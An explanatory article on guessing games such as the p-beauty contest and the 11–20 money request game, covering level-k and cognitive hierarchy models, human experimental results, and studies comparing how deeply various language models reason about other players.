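# Language models in beauty contests, auctions and coordination games: how far they reason about other players

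## What do guessing games measure, and how do people play them?

Guessing games are laboratory games in which players pick numbers and the best number depends on what everyone else picks. To choose well, a player must predict what the others will pick, while they are making the same kind of prediction. Economists have used these games since the 1990s to estimate how many steps of this reasoning people carry out, and they usually estimate one to three. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have also tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same games and compared the results with people's.

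### Keynes's contest and the game of numbers

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest, in a passage that *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (Hahn, Goswami and Mela, 2014) quotes at length. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all entrants. A reader who wants to win picks the faces she thinks others will like, even if she prefers different ones. But the others want to win too, so she should pick the faces that they expect one another to like. Keynes thought professional investors had reached this third degree of reasoning, "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and that a few went further.

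In Keynes's contest, nobody can tell from an entry how many steps of reasoning the entrant took, since any number of steps may lead to the same six faces. The p-beauty contest avoids this problem by having players pick numbers instead. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and a fixed prize goes to whoever comes closest to p times the average of all the picks, where p is a multiplier that everyone knows in advance, usually 2/3. Hahn and colleagues give an example with p = 3/4. Five players pick 5, 15, 20, 40 and 50. The average is 26, three quarters of that is 19.5, and the player who picked 20 wins. Keynes's contest corresponds to p = 1. With p below 1, each further step of reasoning leads to a lower number, so an experimenter can see the steps. The game first appeared in a 1986 book by the economist Hervé Moulin. Nagel encountered it as a classroom demonstration, and *Unraveling in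 Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) turned it into the experiment on which most later work builds.

Suppose p is 2/3. Even if everyone picked 100, the target would be only 66.7, so a pick above 66.7 can never do better than 66.7 and can do worse. A sensible player rules those numbers out. If she believes that all the others do too, the average can be at most 66.7 and the target at most 44.4. If she also believes that the others have reasoned this far, the maximum target falls to 29.6, and another round of the same reasoning lowers it to 19.8. After n rounds the maximum is 100 × (2/3)^n, which falls below 1 at the twelfth round, and only 0 is never ruled out.

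Everyone choosing 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If anyone picks a number above 0, 2/3 of the average is below the highest number picked, so whoever picked that number would have a better chance with a lower one.

Each round of elimination after the first requires another assumption about the other players. A player can rule out numbers above 66.7 just by being rational herself. To rule out numbers above 44.4, she must also believe that the others are rational, and to rule out those above 29.6, she must believe that they believe one another to be rational. Reaching 0 requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A player who doubts any of these assumptions has a good reason to choose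 a number above 0.

Experimenters often vary the rules, and small changes can alter the equilibria. If players may pick only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is a second equilibrium at p = 2/3 in all but the smallest groups. If p is above 1, each further step of reasoning raises the best guess instead of lowering it, and everyone choosing 100 is an equilibrium. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives this as the only equilibrium, but Nagel shows that everyone choosing 0 is also one if the group is large enough that one player choosing differently barely moves the average.

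The game is much easier with two players, because neither needs to predict what the other will choose. The average of two numbers lies halfway between them, so 2/3 of that average is closer to the lower number, which always wins. Choosing 0 is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other number whatever the opponent chooses.

### Counting steps: the level-k model

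A best response is the choice that pays most given what a player believes the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium those beliefs are also correct. The level-k model, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced alongside Nagel in the mid-1990s, keeps the best responses and lets the beliefs be wrong. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, or picks something that stands out. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and best-responds to that. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level 1, and so on up. Random picks between 0 and 100 average 50, so in the beauty contest

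guess of a level-k player = 50 × p^k

which for p = 2/3 gives 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and onward toward 0. The number k that matches a player's choice is her depth of reasoning.

These numbers come from a different process than the elimination argument, which starts from 100 and passes through 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6. Nagel chose p = 2/3 for some of her sessions partly to distinguish the two, because at p = 1/2 both processes give 50, 25 and 12.5. Her subjects' guesses clustered around steps down from 50 rather than around the elimination numbers, so most people seem to start from a guess near the middle and adjust it a few times.

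The formula is an approximation, since a player's own number also moves the average. If M players take part and the others average y, the number that hits the target exactly is p(M − 1)y/(M − p). In a group of eleven whose other members average 50, that is 32.3 rather than 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that anyone tried to work this out. Usually more than one number would win, because the prize goes to the closest pick, however far it is from the target. In a two-player game against an opponent who picks 50, the exact hit is 25, but any number below 50 wins. Kader and Lee therefore call p times the expected average a "best guess" and treat it as a reasonable best response.

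A level-k player holds an odd view of the world, in which everybody else stopped at exactly the same point. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, replaces it with a mixture. A player at step k believes that she faces players of every lower step, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

share of players at step j = e^(−τ) × τ^j / j!

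The parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps in the population. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that τ = 1.5 fits many human experiments. At that value, about 22% of players are at step 0 and 33% at step 1, with the rest higher. A step-2 player assumes that nobody else is at her own step or above, so she believes 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of it, 26.7, whereas a level-2 player would guess 22.2.

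The difference grows with each step. A step-3 player at τ = 1.5 guesses 23.9, against 14.8 for level 3. Continuing the calculation shows that no player in that population ever guesses below about 22.3, however many steps she takes, because she always expects some players to pick at random, which raises the average. Explaining a group that keeps guessing 10 therefore requires a much larger τ. Since a guess of 22 is level 2 in one model and a very high step in the other, a statement about how deeply somebody reasons means little unless it names the model used.

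### The 11–20 game

The beauty contest has other drawbacks as a measure. Some players find 0 by elimination, without counting steps from 50, and a level-k player's best number changes if she is at all uncertain about the others. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a simpler game to avoid these problems. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

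A player who does not want to think about the opponent asks for 20, the highest sure amount. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down, so each shekel below 20 counts as one level of reasoning. These best responses hold even when a player is quite unsure what the other will do. For example, she should ask for 18 as long as she puts the chance of 19 above 52.5%. Undercutting does not reduce the other player's payoff, so a player has no reason to avoid it out of kindness.

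No single request can be an equilibrium, since if both players ask for the same amount, at least one gains by changing. The equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player randomizes, and this makes sense only if every request in use pays the same on average. A request of 20 pays 20 for certain, so the others in use must average 20 too. A request of 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the opponent asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same calculation for requests of 18, 17, 16 and 15 gives chances of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. Together with the 5% for 20, these add up to 75%, and the remaining 25% falls on 15. A request of 14 would then pay only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19 on average, so players don't use it.

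Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The right-hand column below shows what each request would have earned on average against those students.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium share | Students' share | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
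| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 at most |

A single request of 17 is ambiguous, because a level-3 player asks for 17 and an equilibrium player does so one time in five. Under the cognitive hierarchy model, which fits these data best with an average of 2.36 steps, every player from step 3 upward also asks for 17. Only the whole distribution of requests can distinguish these explanations. Equilibrium players would ask for 15 or 16 half the time, but 7% of the students asked for either number. Requests of 17, 18 and 19 made up 74% of the total, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

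The students also wrote down their reasons after choosing. Almost everyone who asked for 18 or 19 described stepwise reasoning, as did 77% of those who asked for 17. Requests of 16 or below were mostly guesses, and only one student explained 16 as a fourth step. These explanations are the best evidence in this literature that people actually reason in steps, and that the steps are more than a convenient way to classify the numbers they choose.

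Students took no more steps when going further cost them nothing extra. In the original game each step costs a sure shekel, which might have explained why they stopped at three steps. Arad and Rubinstein gave 53 students a version in which every request below 20 costs the same three shekels, and 40% chose 19 while only 9% chose 17. Another version, given to 72 students, made 20 more attractive by letting it win the bonus against 11, and 47% chose 19. When the starting point stood out more, people expected others to stay at it and stopped one step below.

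Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found the same shallow reasoning in their own experiment, and repetition did little to change it. Under time pressure, players' choices moved closer to equilibrium. They say this may be a coincidence, and suggest that hurried players are less drawn to the high numbers that look profitable. Either way, a distribution of choices near equilibrium is weak evidence of careful thought.

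### What people choose in the beauty contest

Nagel ran her sessions in a classroom, with 15 to 18 subjects in each and a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. In the first round, none of the 115 subjects who played with p = 1/2 or 2/3 chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Nearly half of the choices were close to one or two steps down from 50, and at most 10% were close to three or more steps down.

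Students in a 45-minute laboratory session might have too little time, or too small a reward, to think harder. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), the working version of an article published in 2002, reports three contests that newspapers and magazines ran for their readers: the *Financial Times* in Britain, *Expansión* in Spain and *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in Germany. Readers had one to two weeks to enter, and the prizes included a pair of business-class flights to New York or Chicago. About 7,900 people entered. In all three contests the most common choices were near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium, which hardly anyone in the laboratory had chosen. Nobody who sent in comments described stopping at exactly four steps of reasoning.

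ChessBase, in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, tried the game on people who calculate ahead as a hobby.

| Source | Who played | p | Average choice | p times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | 48 subjects | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.5 |
| Nagel | 67 subjects | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.5 |
| Nagel | 51 subjects | 4/3 | 60.12 | 80.2 |
| Nagel and colleagues | 3,696 readers of *Expansión* | 2/3 | 25.47 | 17.0 |
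| Nagel and colleagues | 1,476 readers of the *Financial Times* | 2/3 | 18.91 | 12.6 |
| Nagel and colleagues | 2,728 readers of *Spektrum* | 2/3 | 22.08 | 14.7 |
| ChessBase | about 6,000 chess players | 2/3 | 32.2 | 21.5 |

The chess players' guesses were only slightly lower than those of Nagel's subjects. The newspaper readers guessed lower still, but they chose to enter, had time to ask friends and in some cases colluded. The contest instructions may also have affected their guesses. The *Financial Times* explained the rules with an example in which 20 won, and it required entrants to explain their choice. There is no single human average to compare a language model with, since an average of 19 would be low for students but ordinary for *Financial Times* readers.

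People choose lower numbers as they repeat the game. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the choices after each one, and by the fourth round more than half of the choices at p = 1/2 were below 1. Their depth of reasoning did not increase. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the starting point, which was no longer 50 but the previous round's average, and that average kept falling.

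Hahn and colleagues doubt that most players follow any stepwise rule. A single guess can't show whether someone reasoned in steps, because nearly every number fits some starting point and some number of steps. They therefore asked people recruited online to play at six values of p between 0.3 and 1, without feedback. Whatever their starting point and their beliefs about the mixture of opponents, people who reason in steps should guess higher as p rises, along a curve that starts at 0 and bends upward. Hahn and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the players followed this pattern. That seems at odds with the written explanations from Tel Aviv, but part of the difference is surely due to the game, which Arad and Rubinstein designed to make stepwise reasoning the obvious approach. In the beauty contest, it is safer to treat "level 2" as a description of a player's guess than as a finding about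 how the player reasoned.

### Wrong sums or wrong beliefs

A level-2 player guesses 22.2 because she believes everyone else will pick 33.3. She would win if they did, so any error is in her belief, not her arithmetic. Economists say that such players best-respond to non-equilibrium beliefs, meaning beliefs about the other players that do not match what those players do.

This is why the games can help separate the ability to compute from beliefs about other people, and why a single guess usually does not. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) point out in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior* that a player who can think only three steps ahead makes the same choice as a perfectly rational player who expects opponents to think two steps ahead. Conversely, a player who had solved the game and picked 0 would have lost in Nagel's first round at p = 2/3, where the winning region lay around 25. Stopping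 after a few steps can be good judgment, as in the 11–20 game, where the students' most common request, 17, also paid best against the other students.

Some people solve the game but choose not to play the solution. Grosskopf and Nagel report that almost half of the newspaper entrants who sent comments identified 0 as the equilibrium, and that 80% of these chose another number because they expected others to miss it. Most of them chose numbers below 10, which were still too low to win.

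In the two-player contest, 0 wins against any other number, so players don't need to predict what their opponent will choose. *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that a large majority still did not choose 0, which suggests that doubts about other people are not all that keeps players away from it. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the contest with language models, summarizes the human results. It reports that 10% of undergraduates and 37% of the audience at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. The undergraduates averaged 36 and the professionals 22. In groups of eighteen, where the problem is harder, the averages were lower, at 29 and 19. In the 2007 paper, 13 of 132 first-year students in Barcelona chose 0 in their opening round, and 28 chose a number above 50.

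The Barcelona students went on to play several rounds, and some switched between the two versions of the game. Students who had seen their opponent's choices in the two-player game had mostly learned to pick 0. They raised their numbers when they joined a large group, as people would if they understood the game but doubted their new opponents. But students who moved from the large group to the two-player game also raised their numbers, which no belief about an opponent can justify. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that limited reasoning explains more of the high guesses than doubts about others do. The case is strong for first-year students but weaker for the newspaper readers, many of whom explained the equilibrium correctly and gave a sound reason for avoiding it.

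### Standard and reasoning models

Researchers who test language models on these games distinguish standard models from reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Standard models answer without this extended working. Kader and Lee count GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as standard models, and OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as reasoning models. A user can also ask a standard model to think step by step, but this doesn't change the model's training.

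The line between standard and reasoning models has blurred since o1-preview appeared in September 2024. Kader and Lee point out that developers probably trained later standard models on more reasoning tasks, or on the output of reasoning models, so these models may have gained some of the same skill. A model's release date therefore matters as much as its label, and a result for a standard model from early 2024 may not hold for one released a year later.

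## What numbers do language models choose in a single beauty contest?

Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 beauty contests from five earlier studies of people and replaced one player with a language model. They tested five standard models available in 2024, and four of them chose much lower numbers than people had. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (Lu, 2024) tested older models, which chose slightly higher numbers than people. The two studies have no model in common, and their prompts differ in several ways that could affect the results.

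### Five models of 2024 against imaginary students

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's 2024 release. The prompt contains the rules, an instruction to choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and a description of the opponents, such as undergraduates from various faculties. It also describes the model as a member of the same group, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with one number.

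The opponents exist only as a description, so no one wins, and the prompt doesn't mention a prize. Alekseenko and colleagues gave each model each scenario 50 times, each time as a new query, with no examples or feedback. Every answer followed the rules, although early drafts of the prompt had sometimes produced a range instead of a number. Seven of the scenarios vary the basic rules, and the other nine mostly vary who the opponents are.

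The first two scenarios copy the opening round of Nagel's experiment, with 18 players. The table gives each average, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the answers vary) in brackets. The levels come from solving the level-k formula, 50 × p^k, for k.

| Player | Average at p = 1/2 | Level | Average at p = 2/3 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Nagel) | 27.05 | 0.9 | 36.73 | 0.8 |
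| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.14 (11.26) | 0.2 | 35.68 (11.17) | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.94 (4.63) | 1.6 | 21.16 (4.67) | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.72 (9.34) | 1.8 | 17.98 (8.51) | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.28 (3.12) | 2.3 | 17.76 (6.45) | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.42 (19.47) | 1.9 | 9.82 (13.84) | 4.0 |

In both games, four models' average answers were at least ten points below people's, a gap far too large to be chance. The answers of three of these models correspond to roughly two steps of reasoning. Gemini's level of 4.0 is misleading because few of its answers may be close to its average. Its standard deviation is larger than its average, and no answer can be below 0, so it must have given many answers near 0 and some much higher ones.

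Llama's average of 35.68 at p = 2/3 is almost the same as the human average, but its result at p = 1/2 suggests that the match is a coincidence. Anyone who reasons in steps should guess lower at p = 1/2 than at p = 2/3, as Nagel's subjects did. Llama's average was more than six points higher at p = 1/2, a difference that chance would not easily produce in 50 answers. Gemini's average was also higher at p = 1/2, but its answers vary so much that this could be noise.

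A lower guess is not necessarily a better one. If a model had joined seventeen of Nagel's subjects at p = 2/3, and they had guessed 36.73 on average, its best guess would have been 24.0. GPT-4o was closest to that, while Gemini, whose lowest average suggested the deepest reasoning, was furthest away. At p = 1/2 the best guess was 13.1, and all the models except Llama averaged within four points of it. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. That fits the results at p = 2/3, but it fits less well at p = 1/2, because the best guess against real students was far below the students' average and both GPT models guessed slightly above 13.1.

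### Replacing the average with the median or the maximum

Three more scenarios copy a 1997 experiment by John Duffy and Rosemarie Nagel, with 16 players and p = 1/2. The target is half the average of the chosen numbers in one scenario, half the median (the middle number when sorted) in another, and half the largest number in the third. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium in all three.

In the level-k model, a level-1 player assumes the others pick at random. The average and the median are then both about 50, so she guesses 25 in either version. The largest of fifteen random numbers is about 94 on average, so she guesses 47 in the maximum version. People behaved much like this in Duffy and Nagel's experiment. Their numbers were significantly higher with the maximum, and did not differ significantly between the average and the median.

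| Model | Half the average | Half the median | Half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.08 | 26.89 | 31.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.00 | 14.08 | 32.54 |
| GPT-4o | 15.72 | 23.44 | 30.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.60 | 21.86 | 24.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.30 | 32.00 | 46.48 |

All five models chose their highest numbers with the maximum, though Llama's was close to its answer for the average. Four models guessed 3 to 18 points higher with the median than with the average, and Llama guessed 11 points lower. These differences are odd because neither the human results nor the level-k model gives a reason for them. GPT-4o's guess of 23.44 with the median is about one step of reasoning, whereas its 15.72 with the average is closer to two. Alekseenko and colleagues suggest that the models process the two rules differently, but this hardly explains the results. Writers on the game nearly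 always describe the version with the average, so the models may know it better, but this experiment can't test that.

The version with the average is also a check on the first scenario, since it differs only in having 16 players instead of 18 and a slightly shorter description of the students. Four of the models' averages were within two points of their earlier ones, and Gemini's was within five. The results are therefore fairly stable when the prompt barely changes.

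### Two players, where 0 cannot lose

With two players, the target is always closer to the lower number, so 0 is the right answer whoever the opponent is. If the opponent picks 50, for example, a player who picks 0 is 16.7 away from the target and the opponent is 33.3 away.

With three players, 0 is no longer always the best choice. If one player picks 0 and the others pick 30 and 40, the target is 15.6, and 30 wins because it is closer than 0. For this reason, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses the two-player game to identify human subjects with high strategic ability.

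Alekseenko and colleagues ran the two-player contest twice, once with a first-year economics student as the opponent and once with an audience member at an economics or psychology conference. The human averages come from Grosskopf and Nagel.

| Player | Student opponent | Conference opponent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.57 | 21.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.34 | 10.30 |
| GPT-4o | 24.14 | 15.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.48 | 14.20 |
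| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.52 | 10.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.70 | 45.52 |

All the models averaged well above 0. Four still did better than people, because their numbers were lower and the lower number wins. But some of them probably chose 0, the right answer, less often than people did. In the original experiment, 10% of students chose 0. GPT-4o's 50 answers against a student had a standard deviation of only 4.20, and two zeros would have made it at least 4.9, so GPT-4o chose 0 at most once. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini chose 0 at most twice and Claude at most four times. Against a conference opponent, Claude chose 0 in at most three of 50 answers (6%), compared with 37% of the actual audience. Gemini's answers vary too much to give a useful limit.

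The difference between the two columns is a further sign that the models missed the solution. A player who knew that 0 can't lose would ignore the description of the opponent. But four models lowered their numbers by 9 to 15 points when the opponent was a conference-goer instead of a student, which would be sensible in a large group.

GPT-4o's written reasoning in one run shows how this happens. It describes the equilibrium at 0, argues that untrained students won't reach it, predicts that they will choose between 20 and 30, and chooses 22. That would be a good argument with eighteen players. In one run, Gemini chooses 0, but its reasoning relies on the equilibrium rather than on dominance and includes the false claim that two thirds of 66 is still 66. Across all 16 scenarios, the word "dominant" appears in 3.5% of Gemini's explanations and in less than 1% of any other model's.

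The prompt describes the models as having the same knowledge and intelligence as the opponent. A model that took this as an instruction to act like a first-year student would be right not to choose 0, since most first-year students don't. This is only a partial excuse, and it is weaker for the conference version, where more than a third of the real audience chose 0.

### An earlier study that put models below people

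Lu first posted the competing study in April 2024, and the journal version, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025), reports the same one-shot results. The study covers nine models, which actually played one another. The data come from a paper Lu published with Shangmin Guo and others in January 2024, so all the models are at least that old.

In each of 150 one-shot sessions, Lu drew an upper limit at random, up to 1,000. Each model chose a real number between 0 and that limit, and the model whose number was closest to two thirds of the average won a fixed prize. Lu rescaled the choices to the usual range of 0 to 100. One of the nine models, ChatGLM2, produced no usable answers.

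| Model | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 1 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan2 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 | 59.5 | 62.7 |

Lu concludes that the models reason on average between level 0 and level 1, lower than people. This is clearly true of the four models that mostly chose the middle of the range, and of Llama 2, whose choices look random. It is much less clear for the best model, GPT-3.5, whose median is the same as that of Nagel's students and whose average is only about two points higher.

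These levels depend heavily on the starting point. Lu counts steps down from the middle of the range, as most researchers do with people. Counting from the upper limit instead puts the same models between level 1 and level 2.5. GPT-4's most common choice, 44.4, is less than a third of a step below 50 but exactly two steps below 100. Nagel had evidence that her subjects started from 50, but it isn't obvious that language models do. In the first round of a later set of games, with the limit fixed at 100, GPT-3.5 predicted that others would most likely pick a number around 50, then chose 66.67. That is two thirds of the limit and a poor reply to 50. GPT-3.5 had usually chosen half that number in the one-shot sessions.

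Average levels can also be misleading. ChatGLM3 has one of the four highest average levels, even though its average choice was above the middle of the range. This is probably because the formula gives very low numbers much more weight. A guess of 1 counts as nearly ten levels, while a guess of 100 counts as about minus two.

Choosing a number around 33 was also a good strategy in these sessions. The mean of the eight working models' average choices was 47.7, and two thirds of that is 31.8. GPT-3.5, which usually chose 33.3, earned the highest average payoff. A model that had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would usually have lost.

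### Why the two studies disagree

Scoring can't be the main reason, because the models chose different numbers. At p = 2/3, four of the 2024 models had average choices between 10 and 21, while the lowest average among the older models was 38.9.

The two studies' results may differ because they tested different models. Llama 3.1 8B received the same prompts as the other four models of 2024 but chose numbers like those of the older generation, so the prompt alone doesn't produce low guesses. But stronger models didn't consistently guess lower within either study. GPT-4o mini guessed lower than GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 guessed lower than GPT-4. Lu speculates that GPT-4 had absorbed more noisy strategies from its larger training data.

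The prompts differ in at least four ways:

- Alekseenko and colleagues ask for the reasoning first and the number at the end. Lu's one-shot prompt, as printed, doesn't ask for reasoning, and the answer format printed for some later games puts the number before the reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes after the number can't improve it.
- Lu's random upper limit makes the familiar answers useless. A model that remembers 33 or 22 from descriptions of the game has to work out the equivalent for a limit of, say, 734.
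- Lu's prompt gives the number of players but not who they are, whereas the other prompt describes them and puts the model in their group.
- Lu's prompt tells the model to be clever and as rational as possible, and it names a prize. If this had any effect, it should have pushed the numbers down, so it makes the disagreement harder to explain.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) provides separate evidence that wording matters this much. The researchers rewrote seven economic tasks, including the beauty contest, in many ways that left the payoffs unchanged. They fitted a simple model of each language model's choices under some wordings and used it to predict choices under another. The predictions were often worse than those of a model fitted directly to the new wording. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped on average but not in every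 case. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the language models tested, so its steady preference for high numbers under one prompt may not carry over to others.

Lu's models played against other language models, and the 2024 models had no opponents. In a single round, though, a model has only the prompt to go on, so its opponents' choices affect who wins but not which number it chooses.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the prompts. Running GPT-4o on Lu's prompt and GPT-4 on the other would cost little and would largely answer the question.

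### Models released in 2026

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in contests with p = 2/3 against choices that real people had made on the experimental platform MobLab. Each model's score is the share of contests it won, so the results don't translate into levels of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1 had the highest win rate, 17%. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%, GPT 5.6 Sol 10% and GPT 5.4 8%.

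Huang and colleagues take the 17% win rate as a sign that the task is still hard for the best models. That depends on group size, because in a group of six, a player no better than the others would win about 17% of the time. The ranking of the models is more informative. GPT-4.1, a standard model from April 2025, won about twice as often as GPT 5.4, a reasoning model from March 2026. (Kader and Lee compare standard and reasoning models directly, using older models.) But GPT 5.4 did better on multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad, answering 95.6% correctly compared with 78.4% for GPT-4.1. We would expect this pattern if the stronger models guess too close to 0 for ordinary opponents, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did at p = 2/3, but a win rate doesn't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

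## Do models trained to reason think more steps ahead?

Kader and Lee tested a standard model and a reasoning model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most of their games, the reasoning model's choices implied more steps of reasoning than those of the same company's standard model. They also conclude that reasoning models overall outdo typical human players. That claim is much weaker, because it depends on which people the models are compared with and on a statistical model that fits some of the data badly.

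### Six models in the beauty contest

The standard models are GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning models are o1-preview (called o1 below) from September 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from December 2024, and Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode from May 2025.

Kader and Lee gave each model the rules and two worked examples, told it that its opponents were human, and asked it to act as a human decision maker and pick the response it liked most. They offered no money. They collected 100 answers per model for each version of the game, each from a new query, as if they had recruited 100 subjects. They first checked that the models understood the game, for instance by asking which number would win against a given list of choices. All six models answered correctly, so a low score in the game itself doesn't mean that a model couldn't work out a reply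 to known numbers.

They then estimated depth by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. For the level-k model, this gives the share of answers at each level from 0 to 4 and at the equilibrium, allowing some error around each predicted number. For the cognitive hierarchy model, it gives τ, the average number of steps. The baseline version has eleven players and p = 2/3, and each other version changes one feature.

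| Player | Baseline | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 | Two players | Group size not stated | Median instead of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
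| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

The reasoning model has a higher τ than the standard model from the same company in 15 of the 18 comparisons, the same τ in two and a lower τ in one. The pattern is less consistent across companies, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, scored higher in the baseline than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each reasoning model is also newer than its standard counterpart and probably differs from it in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from training to reason.

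The estimates are also sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt no longer included the statement that eleven people were playing, and the number eleven appeared only in an example, GPT-4's τ fell from 2.39 to 0.83 and Claude 4's from 4.00 to 2.15. The multiplier and the numbers in the examples did not change. These drops are about as large as the average gap between the standard and reasoning models in the baseline.

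With two players, o1 behaved almost like a perfectly rational player. Its τ of 7.09 means that it nearly always found the answer, 0, which wins or ties whatever the opponent does. Because of this, the τ does not show that o1 thought seven steps ahead about its opponent. The result is still the best evidence in the study that a reasoning model plays better, since a lower number is never a worse choice in this game. The other five models could all name a winning reply to an opponent who picks 20, but they mostly missed that 0 wins or ties against any choice.

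At p = 4/3, every model except o1 scored 0.00. This game should be easier in one respect, because repeatedly multiplying 50 by 4/3 gives 66.7, then 88.9, then a number above 100, so a player reaches the equilibrium in three steps. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers fall. People also did poorly, with a τ of 0.36. In a 1998 experiment by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt with p = 1.3, the estimate for people was 0.

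### Do reasoning models exceed people?

The human τ of 0.00 in the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 1.09) looks like a poor fit to the data. It would mean that Nagel's 67 subjects picked at random, but their guesses clustered near one and two steps down from 50, and the usual human estimate is about 1.5. Five of the six models, including two standard ones, scored above 1.09 and so would seem to beat people here.

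The comparison changes when the group size is not stated, even though p is still 2/3. The human data for this version come from newspaper contests, with an estimate of 3.01 steps (interval 2.91 to 3.12). Only o1 scored higher. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored almost a full step lower than the newspaper readers. Whether these two models reason more deeply than people therefore depends on whether they are compared with students in a laboratory or with readers who had a week or more to think.

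Some of the estimates for the models are uncertain too. Claude 4's baseline estimate of 4.00 has an interval from 0.00 to 4.23, presumably because a very low τ and a high one fit its answers almost equally well.

Kader and Lee also compared the models' raw answers with people's, without assuming that anyone reasons in steps. They used Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether one set of numbers tends to lie below another across the whole range. The reasoning models were closer to equilibrium than people in nine of 18 comparisons and further away in two, with mixed results in the rest. The standard models were closer in one and further away in eight. The difference between the two kinds of model therefore doesn't depend on τ. But a choice closer to equilibrium isn't always a better one, since a player who chose 0 would have lost to Nagel's subjects.

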